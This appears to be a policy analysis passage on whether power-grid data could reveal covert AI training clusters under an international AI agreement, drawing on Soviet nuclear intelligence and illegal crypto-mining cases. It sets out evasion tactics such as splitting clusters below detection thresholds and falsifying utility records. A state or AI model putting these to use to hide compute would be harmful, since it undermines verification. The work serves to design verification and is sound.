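The economists' method of subtracting known loads is affected most by the growth of grids. They were looking for a load equal to more than a seventh of the region's capacity, while an inspector in the Chinese province would be looking for one equal to a three-hundredth. Tracing the lines to a particular site is just as accurate on a larger grid, but there are many more lines to trace.

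An inspector today would also have to rule out far more sites. According to a US intelligence estimate from about 1961, summarised in *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), the Soviet Union had two diffusion plants and probably a third. A load of 1,000 MW at a place with no city or smelter was therefore very suspicious. Today an openly declared data centre, such as Amazon's in Indiana, can draw that much, and hundreds of others draw more than 10 MW. A state can also split a training run among distant sites connected by fibre. Diffusion plants could send partly enriched uranium to one another, but each still needed long chains of stages connected by pipes.

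Modern satellites make power lines much easier to follow. Early American satellite pictures of the Urals were so cloudy that the National Photographic Interpretation Center could see nothing between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk. Its analysts followed two probable 110-kilovolt lines until they disappeared under cloud near the town of Arti, where the analysts knew of no industry that needed so much power. They also searched part of the region for new factories that might explain its large power supply, and found none in the clear areas. An inspector today could wait for a clear day or use radar, which works through cloud.

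In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, urged officials to build the first plutonium complex beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers would reveal it. The lake removed the need for towers, but infrared images would now show its warmed water.

Rising efficiency is a harder problem, because it reduces the electricity needed for each kilogram of product. Jordan describes steady improvements in barriers and compressors that let American diffusion plants make more with the same power, or the same amount with less. By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering Soviet diffusion plants but was very unsure how efficiently they used it, so its estimates of their output remained poor.

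The CIA also missed the Soviet move from diffusion to centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. A pilot centrifuge plant began enriching uranium at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, a year before Reeves found the photograph. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same work. In a 1964 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. That same year, the Soviet Union completed a full industrial centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, where Reeves had accurately measured the power supply.

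AI chips improve in smaller steps, but at the 1.6-fold annual rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, computing per megawatt would rise fiftyfold in a little over eight years.

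## Unreported cryptocurrency mines and how they were found

Cryptocurrency mines provide the best modern evidence on hidden computing loads. Like AI clusters, they run racks of chips day and night at a nearly flat load, and thousands have operated unreported. The main difference is that most miners hid from their own state and its power company, whereas the host state itself would hide an AI cluster. Many of the people who found mines could read meters and enter buildings, but in the AI case those people would work for the host state.

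Machines that mine Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, guess one number after another, and the first miner to find a valid answer earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Analysts measure a machine's hashrate in terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second and a country's in exahashes (millions of terahashes) per second.

An analyst who knows a country's hashrate can estimate how much power its mines draw, but the estimate depends on which machines they use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists a recent model that uses about 21 watts per terahash per second and an old one that uses 98. One hundred exahashes per second would take about 2,100 MW on the recent machines and 9,800 MW on the old ones.

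### China before and after the ban

China once hosted most of the world's Bitcoin mining. Many miners moved their machines to Sichuan each summer for its surplus hydropower and moved back to coal-burning regions such as Xinjiang for the dry season. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from about 15% in April 2020 to 61% in September. If the global network drew 7,700 MW and two thirds of it was in China, Sichuan's mining load grew by about 2,400 MW in five months, equal to eight clusters like the 300 MW example.

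In June 2021 the Chinese government shut down the country's cryptocurrency mines. Michel Rauchs, who worked on the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimates, noted that China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen sharply before then. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) covers the period after the shutdown.

| Country | Share of world hashrate, August 2021 | Share, January 2022 |
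|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 3.1% | 0.1% |

China's share was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The researchers took this as strong evidence of underground mining, but they doubted that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month.

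The way Cambridge made its map probably explains this. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. Each miner's equipment connects to the pool over the internet, so the pool can see its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. According to the centre's published methodology, a few pools used these addresses to sort their hashrate by country and sent Cambridge the totals. These pools covered only 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge assumed that the remaining miners had the same geographical spread.

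Miners can disguise their location by routing their traffic through another country. The map gave Germany 3.1% of world mining and Ireland 2.0%, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either. Miners normally avoid distant relays because the delay loses them some income, but China's ban gave Chinese miners a stronger reason to hide.

The Cambridge figures suggest that many Chinese mines never stopped. They imply that the world hashrate rose by 16 exahashes per second, from about 121 in August to 137 in September, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30. Unless mining shrank elsewhere, almost half of China's apparent increase must have come from machines that were already running in August but were counted in another country.

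The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, but Hashrate Index, a commercial tracker, has newer estimates. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world in late 2025, with 14.1% of global hashrate. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Hashrate Index's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 12%. That is about 120 exahashes per second, which would take 2,500 to 3,100 MW on recent machines, as much as eight to ten clusters. A Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025) gives separate evidence that mining in China has revived: sales there by Canaan, which makes mining machines, were recovering fast.

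Surveying miners directly gives a very different result. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 firms with almost half of the world's hashrate. The Congressional Research Service reports that these firms used 75.4% of their power in the United States, while Hashrate Index puts the US share at only about 38%. China was not among the survey's top five countries, but firms mining there illegally had little reason to answer.

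Thousands of megawatts of mining therefore seem to have survived for five years in China, even though the government bans mining and can inspect the grid. Some officials may have chosen to leave the mines alone, so their survival doesn't show that officials couldn't find them. It is also weak evidence about whether a single 300 MW site could stay hidden, because the miners spread their machines over many small sites and sometimes used off-grid power.

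### Shortages in Kazakhstan and Iran

Many of the machines that left China went to neighbouring Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power. Electricity demand there normally grew by 1–2% a year, but in 2021 the energy ministry reported growth of about 8%. Three large power stations broke down that October, and the grid company began rationing electricity. The ministry estimated that registered mines were drawing 600 MW and unregistered ones up to 1,200 MW, four times the 300 MW example.

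Cambridge's estimate of Kazakhstan's hashrate, which peaked at 27.3 exahashes per second in October 2021, is consistent with the ministry's total. If the mines drew 1,800 MW, they used about 66 watts per terahash per second, which is plausible for a mixture of old and new machines. At the same rate, the mines that reappeared in China that September would have drawn about 2,000 MW.

Officials then searched for individual sites. In February 2022 the energy ministry, working with local authorities and grid companies, closed 13 mines with a combined load of 202 MW. By mid-March the country's financial investigators had counted 106 closed mines, about half of which their owners had shut down voluntarily. The investigators linked several mines to politically connected businessmen, so people inside the state may have protected some of them.

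The shortages showed that something was wrong, but not where the mines were. They were also caused by a much larger load than that of one AI cluster. A 300 MW cluster alone would have raised that year's growth in demand to 3–4% instead of 8%.

Iran also had blackouts. It licensed miners but charged them far more for electricity than it charged homes and factories, so many mined without a licence on subsidised power. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for four months. Officials put the total load from mining at about 2,000 MW, and Rouhani said 85% of mining was unlicensed, which implies an unlicensed load of about 1,700 MW. The power company offered cash rewards to informers. Police found about 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory near Tehran.

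The Cambridge map missed most of this. In January 2022 it attributed 0.23 exahashes per second to Iran, which would need about 15 MW at the rate calculated for Kazakhstan. A winter shutdown of licensed mines could explain part of the drop, but unlicensed miners also had reason to hide their IP addresses. American sanctions added to this, because foreign pools could refuse to deal with them.

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's government cut off most internet access, and an electricity official said demand had fallen by 2,400 MW because more than 900,000 illegal mining machines had gone offline. That is about 2.7 kW per machine, which is reasonable. But many businesses had closed and people had left Tehran, so mining may not account for the whole drop. An internet shutdown might not reduce an AI cluster's electricity use at all, since the cluster can train a model without a connection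 to the public internet.

### Stolen power in Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for the electricity and the tax, but many operators wire their machines around the meter. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports government figures showing that 13,827 premises stole power for mining between January 2020 and August 2025, costing the utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). At 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 9.1 TWh, or an average load of about 180 MW.

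Most of the sites are tiny. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes July raids on four rented premises in Johor, where 71 machines had been running for about a month. At a typical 3.3 kW each, they would have drawn about 230 kW, or an average of less than 60 kW per site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW.

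Tenaga Nasional finds such sites by applying the energy balance to a single neighbourhood. According to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025), the utility has installed meters on transformers at its substations to look for missing energy. Suppose a transformer supplies an average of 400 kW to a row of shops, the shops' own meters add up to 330 kW, and the wires lose 10 kW. The remaining 60 kW is going to someone who isn't paying for it. That is 15% of the transformer's supply, while stolen power is about 1% of supply across the whole country.

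The utility has also installed smart meters, which report customers' consumption automatically. There were 5.56 million by 2025, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. Between 2021 and 2025, investigators found 5,133 cases of theft by customers with these meters, with losses of 41 million ringgit. That is about 8,000 ringgit per case, compared with 330,000 per mining site in the government's figures. The average may be lower because the meters exposed thefts sooner, because many of the cases involved households rather than mines, or both.

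Weeks, Chan and Ismail's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* describes searches that don't depend on meters, in which drones look for unexpectedly warm buildings and police carry handheld power sensors. Some miners fit heat shields or play recorded birdsong to cover the fan noise, and neighbours have complained about the birdsong. Mining machines also ran for about three years in a largely empty shopping mall on the coast, and were removed only after a TikTok video of them went viral.

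Complaints probably account for a minority of discoveries. cryptonewz's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years* reports 1,699 complaints from 2020 to 2024, or about 340 a year, compared with an average of 2,303 thefts a year. Even if every complaint had led to a different mine, that would be only about 15% of the thefts.

Finding these mines has taken a lot of effort per megawatt. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives totals of 3,049 raids, 75,578 seized machines and 629 arrests from 2022 to May 2026. Together, the machines would have drawn 100 to 250 MW, depending on the models, which is less than the 300 MW example. Police needed thousands of raids because the miners had spread this load across shops and houses and could move to new ones within weeks.

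### Counting mines in the United States

American miners mostly had no need to hide, but the government still struggled to count them. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 sites from company accounts, trade publications, news articles and letters that miners had sent to members of Congress. Analysts found a maximum load for 101 of these sites, totalling 10,275 MW, or an average of about 102 MW each. They knew both the size and the location of only 52 sites.

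The EIA also estimated electricity use from the top down, by multiplying Cambridge's 2023 range for the whole Bitcoin network, 67 to 240 TWh, by the American share, 38%. This gave 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6–2.3% of the country's electricity. The gap equals the annual use of 25 clusters, mainly because nobody knows which machines the miners run. The range runs from the use of efficient machines to that of the least efficient ones that could still make a profit. The American share was also nearly two years old, since the Cambridge map had stopped in January 2022.

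Together, the known sites used about 70 TWh if they ran at 80% of their maximum load, a rough rate based on a few mines. The Congressional Research Service cites a later government estimate of 25 to 100 TWh for 2024, so the range has not narrowed.

To get better data, the EIA obtained emergency permission in January 2024 to make miners report their electricity use every month. Riot Platforms, which mines on the old Alcoa land in Texas, and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and on 1 March the EIA withdrew it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. By April 2026 it had not tried again to survey miners, although its proposed data-centre survey could cover similar sites.

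The EIA found one sign of mining that didn't depend on answers from miners. Five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania had stood idle much of the time. When miners moved in during 2021, the plants' combined generation rose sharply, and a growing share of the electricity was used on site. The EIA already knew about these miners from press articles and company reports, so it didn't discover them this way, but an inspector could look for the same change at other plants.

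### Which clues an outside inspector would have

The next table assumes that the utility works for the host state and that no agreement gives the inspector access to its records.

| Clue | Where it helped | Available to an outside inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' meters | Malaysia | No |
| Gaps between substation and customer meters | Malaysia | No |
| Heat | Malaysia | Yes, from satellites, if the site is large |
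| Complaints and informers | Malaysia, Iran | Sometimes, through witnesses abroad or online videos |
| Network addresses | China | Unlikely for an AI cluster |
| Shortages and fast demand growth | Kazakhstan, Iran | Yes, but mainly in small or overloaded grids |
| A jump in a power plant's output | United States | Partly, from plumes and fuel deliveries |
| Company accounts and machine sales | United States, China | Partly, if the seller is abroad |

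Even with access to the substation meters, an inspector might not find a state's own cluster. Comparing substation readings with customers' bills can reveal electricity that nobody has paid for, but the cluster could have a meter and a paid bill, so the totals would match. The inspector would instead have to find out what the customer did with 300 MW, using contracts, site visits or a list of declared data centres.

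Network addresses exposed miners because a mine must keep sending its guesses to the outside world to earn anything. A cluster training a model in one building doesn't need to keep sending data out, and a host state could link several sites by private fibre. Even for Bitcoin, the addresses were least reliable just after the ban, when miners had the most reason to disguise them.

Heat would be a better clue for an AI cluster than it was for small mines. An inspector can't fly drones over another country's shops, but the example 300 MW cluster gives off about 5,000 times as much heat as one of the Johor premises. A heat shield can hide a warm roof from a drone, but the heat still has to leave the building, and at 300 MW that takes rows of fans or cooling towers. If the state divided the cluster into sites as small as the Malaysian mines, satellites could no longer pick out the buildings, but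 the state would lose most of the cluster's useful computing.

Informers might also be more useful than the Malaysian figures suggest, because more people would know about a large AI site than about a shop full of mining machines. A few people can run the shop, while the AI site needs hundreds of builders, as well as engineers and suppliers. But Iran's government offered rewards to people who reported illegal mines. Someone who reported a state's secret cluster would be exposing the government, and might have to leave the country first.

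## How far power data can help verify an AI agreement

Malaysia's utility could look for missing power because it owned the meters. An inspector under an AI agreement would have only the records the host state agreed to share and whatever is visible from outside. Researchers have proposed several verification schemes for such agreements. Many include power monitoring, but none relies on it alone.

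### Power monitoring in the main proposals

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues list ten ways to detect a secret data centre or training run. An inspector could use five of them without the host state's permission: energy monitoring, satellite images, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. To monitor energy, the researchers suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure grid activity. An inspector who knew how much energy a site received, and which chips it used, could then estimate how much computing it did. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could evade them by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

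*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what known data centres do from checking that there are no hidden ones. It uses power data mainly for the first task. Meters inside a declared data centre would help show how much computing it had done, and the inspector would compare that with the work its operator had declared.

Suppose the 300 MW example is a declared site with 150,000 chips. In 30 days it uses 216 GWh. If the declared training runs should have needed only 200 GWh, the other 16 GWh could have run about 11,000 of the chips for the whole month. But it is hard for an inspector to know how much electricity the declared runs should have needed. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve, and Scher and Thiergart expect that identifying what chips are doing from their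 power use will be hard if a state is trying to mislead the inspector.

To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines power monitoring with satellites, aircraft and human sources to find hidden sites, and also includes power measurements inside known ones.

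The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies learn where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing. It suggested using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records, but did not list electricity statistics.

### What inspectors could detect at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size at which each detection method stops working. The table gives their ratings, first for a site nobody is trying to hide and then for one its owner is concealing. The power figures are based on the earlier estimate that 300 MW runs 140,000 to 185,000 H100s.

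| Size of site | Power with H100s | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 160–210 MW | Works / partly | Works / partly | Works / partly |
| 10,000 H100e | 16–21 MW | Works / fails | Works / fails | Partly / fails |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.6–2.1 MW | Fails / fails | Partly / fails | Partly / fails |
| 100 H100e | 0.16–0.21 MW | Fails / fails | Fails / fails | Fails / fails |

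Satellite imaging requires no permission, flying an aircraft over the site requires access to the host's airspace, and getting power records requires the utility's cooperation. The 300 MW example falls just above the top row if it uses H100s, so all three methods would have some chance of finding it even if the state tried to hide it. If the state split it into ten sites, each would be close to the second row, where all three methods would fail if the state hid the site.

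Smaller sites are harder to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. An operator with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The satellite threshold rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. The result also doesn't apply to disguised sites.

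The amount of computing that 10 MW can support also varies. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, but with cooling included the figure is closer to 5,000 or 6,000. A 10 MW site could hold 10,000 to 12,000 H100e with the chips in the newest operating building at Google's Omaha campus, and about 40,000 with those projected for 2028.

The proposed agreements would often restrict clusters far too small to find in power records. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s if the limit counts 16-bit operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would set the limit at a tenth of that. Both would also require licences for clusters a hundred times smaller than the ones they ban. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 30 kilowatts. Power records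 could help enforce the two bans, but an inspector could not use them to find a cluster of 100 chips that lacks a licence, let alone one with 16 chips.

### Tracking power or tracking chips

*Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that most AI chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres the size of small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity. This is a good argument that the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines would be noticed, but a weaker one that the electricity use would show up in national statistics, since even a 300 MW site is too small to stand out in China's total.

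Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking power. They point out that a state could train a model on many clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty would contain 100,000 chips. A government could afford this even if splitting up the chips made the training run 30% more expensive. Searching by power would also lead inspectors to the wrong buildings, because more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Chips are a more direct target, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which does not represent the organisation's official position, likewise argues that a concentrated supply chain makes verification feasible because fewer companies have to take part.

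But chip tracking has gaps too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing. If those were all H100s, they would draw 1,100 to 1,400 MW, as much as four or five clusters like the 300 MW example. Supporters of chip tracking could reply that export controls are a poor test of it, because under an agreement both sides would audit the factories and China would have promised to cooperate.

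Such audits would not locate chips that companies had already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. They think further work could reduce the number without a known owner to about a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for hidden sites that use chips made before the agreement began.

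The two sides recommend similar measures. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres as well as chips, and the plan in *Introducing Plan A* would use manufacturers' sales records to find chips outside the giant sites. But they disagree about whether a state would need a large site to break the agreement.

How far power data can help depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. Computing per watt also improves each year, by 1.6-fold at the rate given earlier or, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by about 1.34-fold for whole AI supercomputers. Together, these trends would cut the power needed by a factor of 4 to 4.8 a year. A model that takes 300 MW to train today would take 13 to 19 MW in two years and 3 to 5 MW in three, below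 the size at which satellites work reliably.

An agreement that restricted research could slow this decline, and automated AI research could speed it up. The decline also matters less if the aim is to stop anyone from overtaking the most advanced models, because developers with more computing power benefit from better algorithms too. In March 2025, the most powerful AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW. Finding a rival of that size would be much easier than finding every site able to train a model as capable as those of 2025.

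### How large a secret project could be

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. One of its supplements, quoted in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with a median of about 1.5 million H100e. If the median is close to the middle of the range, the world would have about 200 million H100e by then, and the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

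The next table converts these amounts into whole-site power, using the ratios in the earlier table of hardware and the same allowance for cooling.

| Hardware | 0.1%, 200,000 H100e | Median, 1.5 million H100e | 1.4%, 2.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 500–580 MW | 3,800–4,400 MW | 7,000–8,200 MW |
| H100 cluster | 360–420 MW | 2,700–3,100 MW | 5,000–5,900 MW |
| Google Omaha, third building, 2026 | 170–200 MW | 1,300–1,500 MW | 2,400–2,800 MW |
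| Google Omaha, fifth building, projected 2028 | 47–55 MW | 350–410 MW | 660–770 MW |

With H100s, the median project would need nine or ten clusters like the 300 MW example, which would together use 24 to 27 TWh a year, only about a quarter of 1% of China's electricity. With the chips projected for 2028, one site slightly larger than the example would be enough. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a real data centre in Virginia with 88,000 H100e and 82 MW of IT power. The median project would need 17 sites of that size.

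The estimate is about acquiring chips, not powering them. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It also counts only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence", so the Americans might still have strong suspicions. The median doesn't allow for the chance that inspectors find the project later, when it has to house and power the chips.

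The range is an 80% interval, so there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

How quickly an inspector has to find such a project depends on what it could achieve. *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's calculation that a state using a hidden 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation relies on an estimate that, during a period of automated research, AI progress is about six times slower with a tenth of the computing (range 3.5 to 8). If that is right, annual electricity figures could arrive in time to be useful, and an inspector could spend several years investigating. The inspector would have less time if the hidden project also obtained the best algorithms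 from legal companies.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agreement gives the inspector records for every large electricity customer in a country. There are 5,000 ordinary ones and ten hidden AI sites. A test for suspicious loads catches 80% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary customers. It would flag

10 × 0.80 = 8 hidden sites and 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 ordinary customers.

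Only 14% of the 58 flagged customers would be AI sites, and a team that could visit one customer a week would need more than a year to check them all. If the country had only one hidden site, the share would drop to 1.6%, even with an equally accurate test.

The inspector could shorten the list by also looking for cooling equipment in satellite images. Suppose this second test catches 80% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary customers. The table assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

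| Rule for a visit | Hidden sites flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share that are AI sites | Share if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power test alone | 8 | 50 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Both tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 20% |
| Either test | 9.6 | 298 | 3% | 0.3% |

Requiring both tests cuts the number of visits from 58 to about nine, but the inspector would expect to miss between three and four of the ten sites instead of two. Accepting either test finds nearly all the sites but requires about 300 visits.

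Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent channels. The two come from different sources, but the same ordinary building can trigger both tests. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has a flat load and large fans. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which ordinary data centres also have. If 30 of the 50 false alarms from the power test were mines and ordinary data centres, the satellite test might flag all 30, plus one of the other 20. The inspector would have 31 false alarms instead of the 2.5 expected if the tests' errors were independent, and only 17% of the remaining sites would be hidden AI clusters. Removing declared data centres from the list first would help, as would a second signal that a mine doesn't produce, such as a record of AI chip deliveries.

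Two tests that use the same falsified source miss the same sites. For example, an inspector might compare a region's total consumption with a forecast, then search the customer list for customers with flat loads. If the utility has deleted the cluster from the database that supplies both the total and the list, neither test can find it.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a region has a hidden site, and both of the tests described above find nothing. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If every miss happens because the state has falsified records that both tests use, the chance stays at 2.2%, the same as after the first test. An inspector who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of a hidden site by a factor of more than four.

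A second source is better if the host state would have to falsify it separately or can't alter it. Satellite photographs and another country's fuel export records are good examples. Records from several offices under one ministry count as a single source.

### What access an agreement could give

Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods that an inspector can use without the host's consent from those that require it. Collecting most of the useful power data requires consent, and states would have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to secret AI projects.

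| Access | Question it could settle | What would remain uncertain | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Whether a small country's accounts balance | Almost everything in a large country | War, or embarrassment about bad statistics |
| Records for each power plant | Whether a plant burns more fuel than its reported output needs | Who uses the extra power | Commercial secrets, military power supplies |
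| Live data from the grid operator | Which substations supply large, steady loads | Whether the operator has removed a customer | The data shows an enemy where the grid is weak |
| Inspectors' own meters | How much power a particular site draws | Sites without meters, and what the chips are doing | Fear of spying or sabotage through the equipment |
| Visits to flagged sites | Whether AI chips are there | Sites that no test has flagged | Classified networks, trade secrets |

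Published electricity totals would be the easiest data to agree on, and an agreement could make them more useful by requiring monthly figures for each province. Power plant records would give an inspector more to check against coal deliveries and satellite images. Both sources would be cheap, but they would not identify a site.

Live grid data would narrow the search much further, but it is also the most sensitive of the records. A map of which substations supply which loads could serve as a list of targets, as Ukraine's wartime restrictions show. The two sides could reduce the risk by running the inspector's software on a computer in the host country and releasing only a list of unusual loads. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the computer was receiving genuine data, perhaps by comparing the data with readings from a few of their own meters at substations they had chosen.

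Inspectors don't need to trust the operator at places where they install meters. Meters would work best on the lines into declared data centres and at substations near suspected ones. Baker and colleagues recommend that the parties protect the host by vetting sensors extensively and limiting what the sensors can do. Power readings from inside a data centre might reveal when a company was training a new model, so the parties would also have to agree on how much detail the meters send out of the building.

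Only a visit could establish what a suspicious electrical load is for. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may not want foreigners inside data centres that run classified networks. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by letting the host cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect may do little if governments are reluctant to use it.

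A state with a hidden cluster could refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation or as a sign of a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would work only if visits were limited to well-supported suspicions. If inspectors demanded access to all 58 customers flagged by the power test, 50 of the visits would be to innocent customers, and a government could refuse some of those to protect a military site. If inspectors asked to visit only the nine customers flagged by both tests, each refusal would be harder to explain.
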